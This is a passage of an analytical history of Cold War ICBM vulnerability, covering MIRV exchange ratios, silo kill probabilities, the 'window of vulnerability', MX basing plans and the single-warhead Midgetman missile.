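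The formula for several warheads holds only if their failures are independent, which they may not be. If both warheads sent to a silo travel on the same missile, a launch failure removes both. With Hafemeister's figures, two warheads from different missiles have a 77 percent chance of destroying the silo, while two from the same missile have about a 70 percent chance. Washburn describes another problem, bias error, which shifts every shot in the same direction. It can come from a misaligned aiming system or a mistake about the target's location. The warheads then land close together in the wrong place, so the second adds little to the chance of destroying the target.

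Calculations can also go wrong when silos receive unequal numbers of warheads. Roberts (1978), a master's thesis in operations research, reports that some published calculations had incorrectly put expected numbers of weapons into the kill formula. If an attacker has 150 warheads for 100 silos and p is 0.78, putting the average of 1.5 warheads per silo into the formula gives about 10 survivors. But each silo must receive a whole number of warheads, and if half receive one and half receive two, about 13 survive.

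### What the attacker gains for each warhead

None of these formulas mentions what is inside the silo. If each target missile carries n warheads, an attacker who sends k warheads to its silo can expect to destroy n × [1 − (1 − p)^k] of them. Dividing by the k warheads spent gives the exchange ratio:

exchange ratio = n[1 − (1 − p)^k] ÷ k

Against single-warhead missiles the ratio is always below one, so the attacker spends more warheads than it destroys. An attacker who fires k warheads, each with a chance p of success, can destroy at most k × p silos on average. The ratio therefore cannot exceed p, which is at most one. More accurate missiles bring the attacker closer to an even trade, but never past it. The result does not depend on how many warheads the attacker's own missiles carry, because that number does not appear in the formula. The victim determines how many warheads are at risk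 in each silo by choosing how many to put on each missile.

For real forces, the formula gives less dramatic results than the usual description of MIRVs suggests. In Hafemeister's calculation, SS-18s firing two warheads at each of 1,000 Minuteman silos would destroy 77 percent of them. Of the 1,000 Minutemen, 550 carried three warheads each and 450 carried one, so the exchange ratio is about 1.15 against the first group and 0.38 against the second. Over the whole force, the Soviet Union would use 2,000 warheads to destroy about 1,600. If American warheads worked equally well against SS-18s with ten warheads each, the ratio would be about 3.8. By this measure, the SS-18s were much more tempting targets than the Minutemen they threatened.

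An attacker also needs enough warheads to carry out the attack, which the exchange ratio does not measure. The warhead-to-target ratio does, by dividing the number of available warheads by the number of aim points. Sending two warheads to every silo requires a ratio of at least 2. Rathjens's 500 SS-9s gave the Soviet Union 2,000 warheads for 1,000 silos, a ratio of 2, and Wohlstetter's figures gave a ratio of 1.5. The administration projected 420 SS-9s with 1,260 warheads, a ratio of 1.26. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this was too few to endanger Minuteman soon enough to justify starting Safeguard at once, so reprogramming became the crucial assumption. The 308 SS-18s in Hafemeister's example had about 3,080 warheads, or three for each silo.

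A warhead can be used against a silo only if the silo lies within its missile's footprint. During the ABM debate, Time quoted President Nixon as saying that the "footprints" of the SS-9's warheads happened to match the area where the Minuteman silos were. If the silos are too far apart for one bus to reach, the attacker must leave some warheads unused or waste them on silos it has already attacked. The simple formulas assume that any warhead can reach any silo.

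### A hundred missiles on each side

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in 100 silos, and p, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at, is 0.78. This would be true if, for example, nine missiles in ten work and the lethal radius is about 1.7 times the CEP. Two warheads sent to one silo then have a 95 percent chance of destroying it.

In the first case, every missile carries one warhead. If the attacker sends two warheads to each silo, its 100 missiles cover only 50 silos and destroy about 48. The victim still has about 52 missiles, and the attacker has none. Sending one warhead to each of the 100 silos would destroy more, but about 22 of the victim's missiles would survive and the attacker would again have none.

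If every missile instead carries five warheads, the attacker can send two warheads to each silo, 200 in all, using 40 missiles. The attack destroys about 95 of the victim's missiles and about 476 warheads. The victim keeps about five missiles with 24 warheads, while the attacker keeps 60 missiles with 300. The exchange ratio rises from 0.48 to 2.4.

With multiple-warhead missiles, the side that attacks first ends up with 300 warheads against 24. Each government therefore has two motives for striking first, to gain that advantage and to avoid being the side left with 24. With single warheads, the side that waits has the advantage. Later analysts combined such outcomes into indices of stability.

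The second warhead sent to each silo is less effective than the average. It raises the chance of destruction by 17 percentage points, so against a five-warhead missile it destroys about 0.86 warheads on average, fewer than the one used. An attacker interested only in a favourable exchange would therefore send one warhead per silo and keep 400. The reason to send a second is to reduce the number of warheads the victim has left for retaliation from 110 to 24.

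The example leaves out submarines and bombers, which limits what it can show about a real decision to attack. The analyst Douglas Brooks made the same objection to the 1969 debate in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a set of letters about the society's report. He argued that the small differences between estimates of Minuteman's vulnerability had no real significance. He thought the important question was whether the whole American force could still retaliate, and that the Polaris submarines had largely ensured it could. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, replied that the committee knew the percentage of surviving Minutemen was not the purpose of national defence, but had to limit its inquiry somehow. Brooks's criticism applies to any exchange calculation that covers only silos, because an attack that is a good trade in warheads could still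 bring retaliation from the forces left out.

### Downloading and spreading

A country that wants to make its missiles less attractive targets can download them, leaving one warhead on each, or spread the same number of warheads over more missiles and silos. The two changes have different effects, which are easiest to see when only one side makes them. In the table below, country A keeps 100 missiles with five warheads each and attacks country B with two warheads per silo. As before, p is 0.78.

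| Country B's force | A's warheads per silo in B | Warheads A spends | Warheads B loses | Warheads B keeps | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 silos, five warheads in each | 5 | 200 | 476 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 100 silos, one warhead in each | 5 | 200 | 95 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 500 silos, one warhead in each | 1 | 500 | 238 | 262 | 0.48 |

Downloading makes B's silos poor targets, because A now uses 200 warheads to destroy 95, but it does not protect them. A still has five warheads for every silo and can still destroy 95 of the 100. That leaves B with five warheads for retaliation instead of 24, which is the arithmetic behind Podvig's defence of multiple warheads. A's advantage also grows, from five times as many warheads as B before the attack to about 60 times as many afterwards. The exchange ratio measures how many warheads an attacker uses for each one it destroys, and a government with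 warheads to spare may accept a poor ratio.

One-sided downloading reduces A's temptation to strike first, but B still has reason to do so. A's missiles still carry five warheads each, and B still fears losing its own missiles. If B sends one warhead to each of A's silos, it destroys about 78 missiles carrying 390 warheads, leaving A with 110. If B waits for A's attack, A keeps 300 warheads and B keeps only five.

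If A downloads too, B's silos become safer because A has only 100 warheads to use against 100 silos, as in the single-warhead case described earlier. A country that downloads reduces both the reward for attacking its own silos and the threat to the other side's. To make its own silos harder to destroy without building more, it needs its opponent to give up warheads.

If B spreads its 500 warheads across 500 silos, each silo holds only one warhead, and A has only one to send to each. If A sends two to each silo, it runs out after 250 silos and leaves 262 missiles intact. If it sends one to each, it destroys 390 and leaves 110. To destroy 95 percent of them, it would need 1,000 warheads, twice as many as it has.

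This protection is expensive, because B has to build 400 more missiles and 400 more silos. It also leaves A vulnerable, since B still has 500 warheads and could destroy 95 of A's missiles with 200 of them, holding 300 in reserve. If A also spread its warheads over 500 silos, either side would have to use its whole force in an attack, and at least 110 enemy missiles would still survive.

### Accuracy and fratricide

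All these results change with p. The next table shows how many warheads an attacker must send to each silo to destroy at least 95 percent of the silos, and how many that takes in total against 100 silos. The last two columns give the exchange ratio when each target missile carries one warhead or five.

| Kill probability, p | Warheads needed per silo | Total for 100 silos | Exchange ratio, one warhead per missile | Exchange ratio, five warheads per missile |
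|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9 | 900 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 500 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 300 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 0.78 | 2 | 200 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 4.8 |

An attacker with 500 warheads cannot carry out such an attack if p is 0.30. At 0.50 it can, but it uses all 500 and destroys slightly fewer than that. Five warheads on each missile therefore give little advantage to a country with inaccurate missiles, at least if it wants to destroy nearly all of its opponent's force. As p rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the number of warheads needed for the attack falls from 500 to 100, so a guidance programme could alarm the other side as much as a new missile.

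The table assumes an attacker can send as many warheads to one silo as it likes. In practice the first explosion may disable the warheads that follow, an effect called fratricide. Hafemeister lists the electromagnetic pulse, wind, dust and ionised air among the causes. He thinks an attacker would probably send at most two warheads to a silo, one to explode in the air and one on the ground, and that they would have to arrive less than about ten seconds apart. With his figures for the SS-18, three independent warheads per silo would destroy 89 percent of the Minuteman silos, but two would destroy only 77 percent, so the limit would save about 120 of the 1,000 missiles.

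Fratricide protects silos best when the attacking missiles are inaccurate. If each warhead has a 0.50 chance of destroying its target, an attacker needs five per silo to destroy at least 95 percent of the silos. If fratricide limits the attacker to two per silo, it destroys 75 percent, and a victim with 100 five-warhead missiles keeps about 125 warheads. At 0.95, one warhead per silo is enough, so the attacker doesn't need to send a second one that fratricide could destroy.

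Even two warheads aimed at the same silo may interfere with each other. If any explosion there disables the second warhead, the second can help only where the first never arrived. In the example where p is 0.78 because nine missiles in ten work, the chance of destroying the silo then falls from 95 to about 86 percent, and about 14 missiles out of 100 survive instead of five. If each carries five warheads, the victim has about 71 for retaliation, three times as many as without interference. The exchange ratio falls only from 2.4 to 2.1, so the attack still destroys more warheads than it uses, but it is much more dangerous to the attacker.

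Anything that weakens attacks in general, as fratricide does, affects both countries. Leitenberg points out that the constraints on American counterforce weapons would also weaken a Soviet attack, so more of the American weapons would survive it.

Nobody could measure p for a real attack in advance, and there were serious doubts about whether either side could carry one out. The two sides also had reason to choose different values. An American planner who wanted to be sure of retaliating would assume that Soviet missiles worked well. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, whose 1969 testimony the Federation of American Scientists reprinted, said the assumptions that mattered were those of Soviet leaders considering a first strike, who would have to be conservative because they could never be certain their missiles were reliable. If each side had 100 five-warhead missiles and the Soviets attacked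 with two warheads per silo, an American planner who assumed a p of 0.78 would expect 24 American warheads to survive, while a Soviet planner who assumed 0.50 would expect 125.

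## Vulnerable silos and the search for a remedy, 1974 to 1983

After 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. By the end of the decade many Americans expected that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy nearly all their ICBMs with a fraction of its own. They called the years before the United States could field a remedy the "window of vulnerability". The Air Force was developing a new missile, the MX, with ten accurate warheads, and successive U.S. administrations spent years looking for a safe place to put it.

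The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by Brent Scowcroft, counted nearly 1,400 Soviet ICBM launchers with over 5,000 warheads, against 1,047 American launchers with about 2,150. The Soviet Union thus had almost five warheads for every American silo, while the United States had about one and a half for every Soviet silo. The United States led at sea, with about 5,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's almost 2,000.

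### The window of vulnerability

The fear centred on the Soviet Union's more than 600 SS-18 and SS-19 missiles. These were large enough to carry many powerful warheads, and in October 1977 Soviet engineers began testing versions with better guidance. American intelligence estimated that half the warheads from these versions would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In 1981 it estimated that an attack with two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman missiles, and about 90 percent by the mid-1980s.

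Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes a common assumption of the time that the Soviet Union could soon do this with as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. If all 210 were SS-18s with ten warheads each, they would carry 2,100 warheads, or two for each American silo. Nearly 1,200 Soviet missiles would remain.

The United States would still have its submarines if it lost its ICBMs, but critics of the SALT II treaty argued that submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, which would leave an American president with little to attack except cities. The Soviet Union could respond by destroying American cities with the missiles it had held back, and a president who foresaw this might not retaliate at all. Soviet leaders might therefore take more risks in a crisis, even if they never fired anything. On this view, the United States needed a land-based missile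 that could survive an attack and then destroy Soviet silos. Better protection for the existing Minutemen would meet only the first of these requirements.

### Harder silos, faster launches and defences

The Air Force had already strengthened its silos from 300 pounds per square inch, for the first Minuteman III silos, to about 2,000. In *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a secret RAND study for the Air Force, Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975) warned that hardness would matter relatively little once Soviet CEPs fell to about 300 metres. By Hafemeister's figures, strengthening a silo from 2,000 to 5,000 pounds per square inch reduces an SS-18 warhead's single-shot kill probability from about 63 to 42 percent, but the probability rises to 88 percent if the warhead then becomes twice as accurate. Hardening lowers the exchange ratio for a while, but it does not change the number of silos an attacker has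 to hit or the number of warheads in each.

Launch under attack would reduce the exchange ratio almost to zero by emptying the silos before the attacking warheads arrived. It cost little and was available at once. It also worked as well for a ten-warhead missile as for a single-warhead one, so it gave nobody a reason to spread warheads across more missiles. The danger was that a president would have less than half an hour to decide, from sensor data, whether to fire missiles that nobody could call back. President Nixon had said in 1972 that relying solely on launch on warning would force the country to live "at the edge of a precipice".

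By 1979 the American war plan included a launch-under-attack option, meant to let the United States fire its missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them. The National Security Archive (2019) published a memorandum from that autumn in which William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected to the option. Odom thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" and pointed out that the American missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos". The first objection is more serious, because a government can choose other targets but cannot undo a launch that follows a false alarm.

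Another possibility was to defend the silos with interceptors. Defending a silo is easier than defending a city, because the defence has to save only some of the silos and a warhead that explodes a short distance away does no harm. But the attacker can offset each successful interception with one more warhead, and it can use several on a silo that holds ten and still destroy more warheads than it uses. The ABM Treaty also allowed too few interceptors for a large defence. The Commission thought defending silos this way would be difficult if an attacker could send many warheads to each one.

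### Two hundred missiles among 4,600 shelters

Congress had stated in 1976 that the MX must have a survivable base on land. In September 1979 President Carter chose to hide the missiles under a plan that officials called multiple protective shelters and nearly everyone else called the shell game. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* describes the plan in its final form, which called for some 4,600 concrete shelters in the Southwest to conceal 200 missiles. Each missile would move among 23 shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which one held it.

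An attacker who cannot tell which shelters hold missiles must hit them all. The 200 missiles carried 2,000 warheads, so the shelters held an average of 0.43 warheads each, less than a silo with a single-warhead missile. The exchange formula still applies, with this average in place of the number of warheads on each missile. The next table compares Carter's plan with an MX force in ordinary silos and with a smaller shelter system that the Reagan administration considered in 1981. It assumes two Soviet warheads per aim point and the same kill probability as in the earlier examples, 0.78.

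| Plan | Aim points | Average MX warheads at each | Soviet warheads needed | MX warheads surviving | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MX in silos | 100 | 10 | 200 | 48 | 4.8 |
| 100 MX in 1,000 shelters | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 48 | 0.48 |
| 200 MX in 4,600 shelters | 4,600 | 0.43 | 9,200 | 97 | 0.21 |

The Soviet Union did not have 9,200 ICBM warheads in 1983. Sending one to each shelter would have used 4,600, nearly its whole force, and left few for the Minutemen. About 44 of the sheltered missiles, with 440 warheads, would have survived. The smaller system would have given the attacker as poor an exchange ratio as single-warhead missiles in silos, but the Soviet Union had far more than the 2,000 warheads needed to attack it. *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), a study for Congress, therefore gave the smaller system very poor prospects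 in a determined attack.

Shelters also made interceptors far more useful. If one interceptor guards each missile and can destroy one warhead, an attacker who does not know where the missile is must send a second warhead to each of its 23 shelters. Two hundred successful interceptors would therefore force the Soviet Union to use 4,600 extra warheads. But the system depended on keeping the missiles' locations secret. If Soviet intelligence learned which shelters were occupied, the attacker would again have 200 targets with ten warheads in each, and 400 Soviet warheads would destroy about 1,900 American ones. The Soviet Union also had to be able to verify that the shelters held only 200 missiles without learning where they were.

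The number of shelters made sense only if the number of Soviet warheads stayed limited, as SALT II required. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, but the Senate never ratified it. It allowed each side 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs and froze the number of warheads on existing types, at ten for the SS-18 and six for the SS-19. If the Soviet Union had used its whole allowance for 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, they would have carried about 6,150 warheads, enough to send one to every shelter and existing American silo with about 500 left over. The treaty also permitted one new type of missile with up to ten warheads. Even if this had replaced all the SS-19s, the total would have been 8,200, still too few to send two to each shelter.

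A limit on launchers alone would not have been enough. The SS-18 and the MX each carried ten warheads, but the SS-18 was more than twice the size and had room for more. If the Soviet Union had put 20 smaller warheads on each of its 308 SS-18s, it would have gained 3,080 warheads without building any new silos. American intelligence predicted in the early 1980s that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988 if it did not comply with the treaty. It could then have aimed two at each shelter, reducing the number of surviving MX warheads from 440 to about 97. The United States would have had to build about 4,600 more shelters to bring the Soviet Union back to one warhead per shelter.

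GAO, the audit agency of Congress, warned that without a treaty the Soviet Union could build enough weapons to neutralise the MX, and that adding missiles, shelters or interceptors would be expensive. James Woolsey, who served on two government panels on the MX, told the broadcaster WGBH that shelters combined with SALT II were a "grade C solution", complicated but workable. Some of the people who warned most loudly about the window of vulnerability also criticised SALT II, the treaty on which this solution depended.

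Hiding the MX would not have reassured the Soviet Union about its own silos. The 200 missiles would have carried enough warheads to send two to each of the 820 MIRVed ICBMs the treaty allowed the Soviet Union, with 360 left over. In a crisis, the United States would have been less afraid of losing its missiles, but the Soviet Union would have been more afraid of losing its own.

### Could the attack have worked?

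Some analysts doubted that the silos were as vulnerable as the calculations suggested. In 1976 John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin, in an article subtitled "The Balance Between Prudence and Paranoia", argued that the usual estimates left out many of the practical problems of an attack. In 1983 Bunn and Tsipis quantified these problems. They began with two warheads per Minuteman silo, a CEP of 250 metres and 75 percent reliability, which gave a result close to the Pentagon's. They then made the assumptions less favourable to the attacker, one at a time.

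| Assumption changed | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| CEP 10 percent larger | 66% |
| Reliability 10 percent lower | 67% |
| Effective explosive power 25 percent lower | 66% |
| Silos 20 percent harder | 68% |
| Light interference between warheads | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

Bunn and Tsipis considered these changes modest. Soviet engineers tested most of their missiles over a range of 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000. Neither side had flown an ICBM over the North Pole, the route a real attack would take, and nobody had exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. They concluded that an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the force, and that a more precise estimate was not realistic.

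They also worried about bias, the error that shifts every warhead in the same direction. Random errors largely average out over 2,000 warheads, but a bias affects them all, so the attacker cannot count on an average result. A bias of less than about 100 metres hardly matters against a Minuteman silo, but one of 280 metres would reduce the 45 percent in the table to 31 percent. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, participants in the vulnerability debate had rarely been challenged on accuracy, partly because test results were among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

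Timing was another difficulty. Builder and colleagues calculated that two warheads aimed at the same silo must arrive at least three to five seconds apart to avoid fratricide. But all the warheads aimed at neighbouring silos must arrive within about 10 to 18 seconds, before shock waves spread from one target to the next. A missile sent to replace one that had failed late in its powered flight might start six minutes behind the rest and would have to catch up. The reprogramming that Wohlstetter had relied on in 1969 was therefore much harder to fit into a single coordinated attack than his calculation suggested. An attacker could send a second wave later, but the surviving Minutemen might have been launched by then.

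Even a perfect attack on the silos would leave most American warheads untouched. Submarines at sea were out of reach, and the Commission explained that the Soviet Union could not easily destroy both the bombers and the ICBMs. Soviet submarine missiles could reach bomber bases quickly but were too inaccurate to destroy silos, and the Soviet ICBMs that could destroy them took longer to arrive. If the Soviet Union fired both at once, explosions on the bomber bases would give the United States more than a quarter of an hour to launch its ICBMs. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that both arrived together, most of the bombers on alert would already be in the air. Bunn and Tsipis added that an attack on the silos alone would cause 20 to 40 million civilian casualties, so no Soviet leader could expect the United States to treat it as a limited strike.

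Defenders of the window argument reasonably replied, according to Medalia, that the United States should not stake its missiles on the chance that Soviet planners would have trouble with their timetables. To them, the important question was whether Soviet leaders believed the attack would work. They also argued that 20 years of satellite measurements and test flights had shown how large most of the errors were, and that intelligence agencies did not expect these errors to save the silos. Planners had to consider future missiles too, and Bunn and Tsipis accepted that accuracy had roughly doubled every seven years. They calculated that if the SS-19's CEP fell by half, an attack would destroy more than 80 percent of the Minutemen even if several things went wrong.

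This was a good argument for starting work on a more survivable missile, but it gave less support to the claim that the United States was already in danger, which Soviet records have since undermined. Podvig found in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who worked on missile programmes, that the improved SS-17s, SS-18s and SS-19s had a CEP of about 350 to 400 metres. Using that figure in Bunn and Tsipis's basic calculation reduces the share of silos destroyed from 72 percent to between 43 and 51 percent, even if nothing else goes wrong. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force of 1991 had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier, and concludes that the window of vulnerability never existed.

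American estimates of Soviet silos erred in the same direction. Intelligence agencies put the silos' strength at 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, while the Kataev papers show none above 1,500 and about 40 percent at 150 or less. The Americans therefore exaggerated both the threat to their own silos and the number of Soviet missiles that would survive American retaliation. They were right, though, that Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate. In 1988 the Soviet Union deployed missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, about the accuracy the Americans had feared in 1978.

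### Why no plan won

By the time Reagan took office in January 1981, every way of basing the MX had powerful opponents. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1980, the Air Force argued for shelters, while others worried that they would irreversibly damage the environment in Nevada and Utah. Reagan had campaigned for the missile but against the shelters. Woolsey compared this to wanting a new tank gun but opposing tank armour, since shelters were the only way anyone had found to make the MX survivable.

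The alternatives divided the armed services and Congress. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, reportedly favoured carrying the MX on aircraft, first on existing transports and later on a new type that could stay in the air for days, but several leading members of Congress and some Air Force generals attacked the idea. Some members of Congress liked the idea of small submarines, but the Air Force opposed it, and the Navy showed no interest in a project that might compete with Trident. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) identified five workable basing methods, all with serious risks, high costs or other large drawbacks. None was likely to protect the MX much before the end of the 1980s, when the window of vulnerability was supposed to have closed already.

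Weinberger asked a panel under the physicist Charles Townes for advice. According to Woolsey, who sat on it, the panel suggested putting 100 missiles in 100 vertical shelters and leaving room to add empty ones if no better option was found. Reagan rejected this in October 1981. In 1982 his administration proposed "dense pack", which would have put 100 missiles in 100 very hard silos close together. The first Soviet warheads to explode were supposed to destroy those behind them. If this failed, the Soviet Union would have only 100 targets, with ten warheads in each. Congress rejected the plan that December. Woolsey thought many members voted against it because they did not understand it and because it reversed everything they had heard about the need to spread missiles out.

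The Commission blamed the demands placed on a single weapon. The MX had to be large, accurate, quick to deploy and safe on land even without help from submarines or bombers, all under treaties that counted launchers. Together these requirements had made the problem "virtually insoluble". The treaties encouraged both sides to put many warheads on each missile, and so did cost, because ten warheads on one missile need only one expensive guidance system. In April 1983 the Commission proposed a short-term answer, which was to put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 770 of the 1,000 American warheads on those missiles, even if the attack went badly.

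## The single-warhead small missile, 1983 to 1992

The Commission proposed putting the MX in existing silos for the 1980s and developing a smaller missile for the 1990s. The new missile would weigh about 15 tons instead of nearly 100 and carry one warhead instead of ten. The Air Force called it the Small ICBM, and almost everyone else called it Midgetman. In the version the Air Force preferred, each missile would ride on an armoured launcher that could drive away at the first warning, so an attacker would have to bombard thousands of square miles to be sure of destroying the force.

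### Lowering the value of each target

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces expected missiles to become so accurate that even the hardest silos might not survive an attack after the end of the century. Putting only one warhead on each missile limits what an attacker gains, because each warhead used against such a missile can destroy at most one. A light missile can also be moved. The Commission applied the same reasoning to submarines. It worried about relying on a few large ones with about 200 warheads each, and recommended research on smaller boats with fewer missiles.

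Arms control would have to change too. Like the SALT agreements, President Reagan's proposal in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) encouraged putting many warheads on each missile. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (1983), it would have allowed each side 5,000 warheads on 850 ballistic missiles, an average of nearly six per missile. A thousand single-warhead missiles alone would have exceeded the missile limit while using only a fifth of the permitted warheads.

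The Commission wanted treaties to set equal numbers of warheads of roughly equal power and let each side choose its own missiles. It thought counting an SS-18 and a small missile as one each would be "destabilizing in the extreme". It considered moving to less vulnerable missiles more important than cutting warheads quickly, and it accepted that more launchers would cost more to operate.

The Commission also asked for a small missile accurate enough to destroy hardened Soviet targets. Such a missile could still attack SS-18s, so American deployment alone would not remove the reward for an American first strike. That reward would remain until the Soviet Union replaced its own MIRVs.

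The Air & Space Forces Association's *In Focus* (1983), a column in an air power magazine, called the hope that Moscow would follow an American example "probably optimistic". It complained that the Commission had not explained why Soviet leaders would accept rules that outlawed their advantage in large missiles.

The Soviet Union built a mobile single-warhead missile, the SS-25, years before the United States could have. It was already testing the SS-25 in 1984, along with the ten-warhead SS-24, according to *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile*. The Congressional Budget Office's *Forgoing SALT* (1986) put the number of Soviet SS-25s at 75 by 1986. The same study assumed that all 308 SS-18s would still be in service ten years later, in a new version with 14 warheads each. Soviet planners evidently saw the value of a small mobile missile but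 treated it as an addition to their large ones.

### Gore, Kissinger and the build-down

The idea predated the Commission's report. Al Gore, then a congressman from Tennessee, had proposed in 1982 that both countries move to single-warhead ICBMs. Kissinger, one of the Commission's senior counsellors, made a similar proposal in *Time* magazine in March 1983, about two weeks before the Commission reported. In 1970 he had helped to prevent a ban on MIRVs, which the Commission now wanted to move away from.

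Some members of Congress preferred a "build-down", proposed by Senators William Cohen and Sam Nunn, under which each country would destroy two old warheads for every new one it deployed. Supporters then varied the ratio to favour some weapons over others. One proposal would have required a country to destroy three warheads for each new one on a MIRVed ICBM. At that ratio, deploying 100 MX missiles with 1,000 warheads would have required the United States to destroy 3,000 old ones, more than its whole ICBM force carried. The rule would have discouraged new MIRVs without banning them, but it would have required no reductions for missiles already deployed, such as the Soviet SS-18s. Reagan added a form of build-down to his START proposal in October 1983. The Soviet delegation left the talks that December without agreeing to it.

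### Why the Commission also wanted the MX

Although the Commission wanted each target to hold fewer warheads, it also recommended putting ten-warhead MX missiles in 100 old silos. It gave several reasons. It believed that Moscow bargained only over weapons the United States was building, and cited the ABM Treaty, which followed an American decision to deploy a missile defence. It also argued that cancelling the MX after spending more than $5 billion on it would suggest a lack of will, and that no other new missile could threaten hardened Soviet targets as soon.

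Critics thought the recommendation contradicted the principle. *About the Need for the Mobile, Small ICBM in the 1990s* (Collins, 1988) lists among them Senators Carl Levin and James Exon and the heads of two scientists' groups that favoured arms control. They argued that an accurate missile in a vulnerable silo was destabilising because it threatened Soviet silos and was itself a rich target. In a 1983 study, the Congressional Budget Office expected few of the 100 missiles to survive if the United States waited out an attack. It added that Soviet planners could not be sure of this, and that the United States might launch the missiles on warning.

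The Commission replied that the silos' weakness was tolerable for a few years, because an attacker could not surprise both the ICBMs and the bombers. It also said that 100 MX missiles could not threaten a first strike, since they had too few warheads to attack every Soviet ICBM. This second answer is weak, because by its own reasoning the Commission should have counted Soviet warheads rather than silos. At two warheads per silo, the 1,000 MX warheads could attack 500 silos. If planners chose the silos of all 308 SS-18s and 192 of the SS-19s, those missiles would carry about 4,200 warheads, roughly four-fifths of the total on Soviet ICBMs.

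The combination made more sense politically. A later *In Focus* column described a coalition of committed hawks and arms control supporters, and warned that removing any part of the package would break up the coalition. Some critics of the defence budget had accepted the MX because they saw no other way to get the small missile, and they suspected the Air Force of wanting only the MX. General Bennie Davis, who commanded the bombers and ICBMs, had to insist that his service supported Midgetman "wholeheartedly". Congress approved the package in May 1983, but later cut the number of MX missiles in silos to 50 and asked for a safer way of basing any more.

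### The missile and its launcher

The Commission had suggested a missile of about 30,000 pounds, but preliminary Air Force studies found that carrying a warhead and guidance system able to destroy hardened targets might require one of up to 39,000 pounds. Some members of Congress saw this as sabotage and threatened to hold back the MX unless the Air Force promised to keep to 30,000. The design eventually came to about 37,000 pounds.

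The launcher had to be fast and strong, and a heavier missile made it slower. GAO's *Status Of The Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Program* (1985) reported that industry had first expected the launcher to weigh 120,000 pounds, but that the Air Force by then expected 150,000 to 180,000. The missile was to carry a 1,000-pound payload 6,000 nautical miles. It could not also carry decoys against Soviet defences unless the Air Force accepted a shorter range or moved the missiles to northern bases.

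Collins, an Air Force officer who had been responsible for developing the launcher from 1984 to 1987, described how it worked. A tractor with a diesel engine of about 1,200 horsepower pulled a trailer that held the missile in a canister. When an attack was imminent, the crew stopped, retracted the tyres and lowered the trailer until it sealed against the ground. Its low triangular shape then stopped a nuclear explosion's wind from lifting or rolling it. To fire, the crew raised the canister, which ejected the missile before its engine lit.

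The Air Force wanted the launcher to withstand a blast pressure of at least 30 pounds per square inch, compared with about 2,000 for a Minuteman silo. The launcher could not survive a near miss, so it depended on the attacker not knowing where it was. One plan was to let the launchers roam at random over large military reservations in the Southwest. The other was to park one or two at each of some Minuteman silos in the northern states and drive them away on warning. The second plan would need fewer people and less money, and by 1988 the Air Force had chosen it for the first missiles.

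### How many warheads a barrage needs

An attacker who cannot find the launchers can still bombard the whole area where they might be. This is called a barrage. If the launchers are spread evenly, the share destroyed equals the share of the area that the explosions cover. The number of warheads needed is therefore

warheads needed = share of launchers to be destroyed × dispersal area ÷ area one warhead can disable

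Collins assumed Soviet warheads of 500 kilotons, the average at the time. His totals, which allow for some missiles failing, imply that each warhead would disable launchers over about 2.3 square miles if they could withstand 30 pounds per square inch, and over a little more than one square mile if they could withstand 50. Hardening is valuable because it shrinks this area. By his figures, the same warhead would destroy vehicles that could withstand only 3 pounds per square inch over about 22 square miles.

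If the 500 launchers had enough warning to spread over 22,000 square miles, an area almost the size of West Virginia, an attacker would have to cover 11,000 square miles to destroy half of them. At 2.3 square miles per warhead, that would take about 4,800 warheads, close to Collins's figure of 4,700. The attacker would use about 19 warheads for each of the 250 American warheads it destroyed. In the earlier example of 100 MX missiles in silos, it destroyed nearly five warheads for each one it used.

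Accuracy makes almost no difference to a barrage, because an explosion anywhere in the target area helps to cover it. The guidance improvements that had made silos vulnerable would therefore not have threatened Midgetman. Large missiles would have threatened it, because they could carry more explosive power. Warning time also matters, because the launchers keep moving until the warheads arrive. The next table gives Collins's estimates of the warheads needed to destroy 90 percent of the force after different amounts of warning.

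| Attack | Dispersal area, square miles | Warheads needed if launchers withstand 30 psi | Warheads needed if they withstand 50 psi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles, with about half the warning of an ICBM attack | 10,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| ICBMs, with up to 30 minutes' warning | 22,000 | 8,700 | 16,900 |
| Any missiles, after at least 12 hours' warning | over 44,000 | over 17,400 | over 33,800 |

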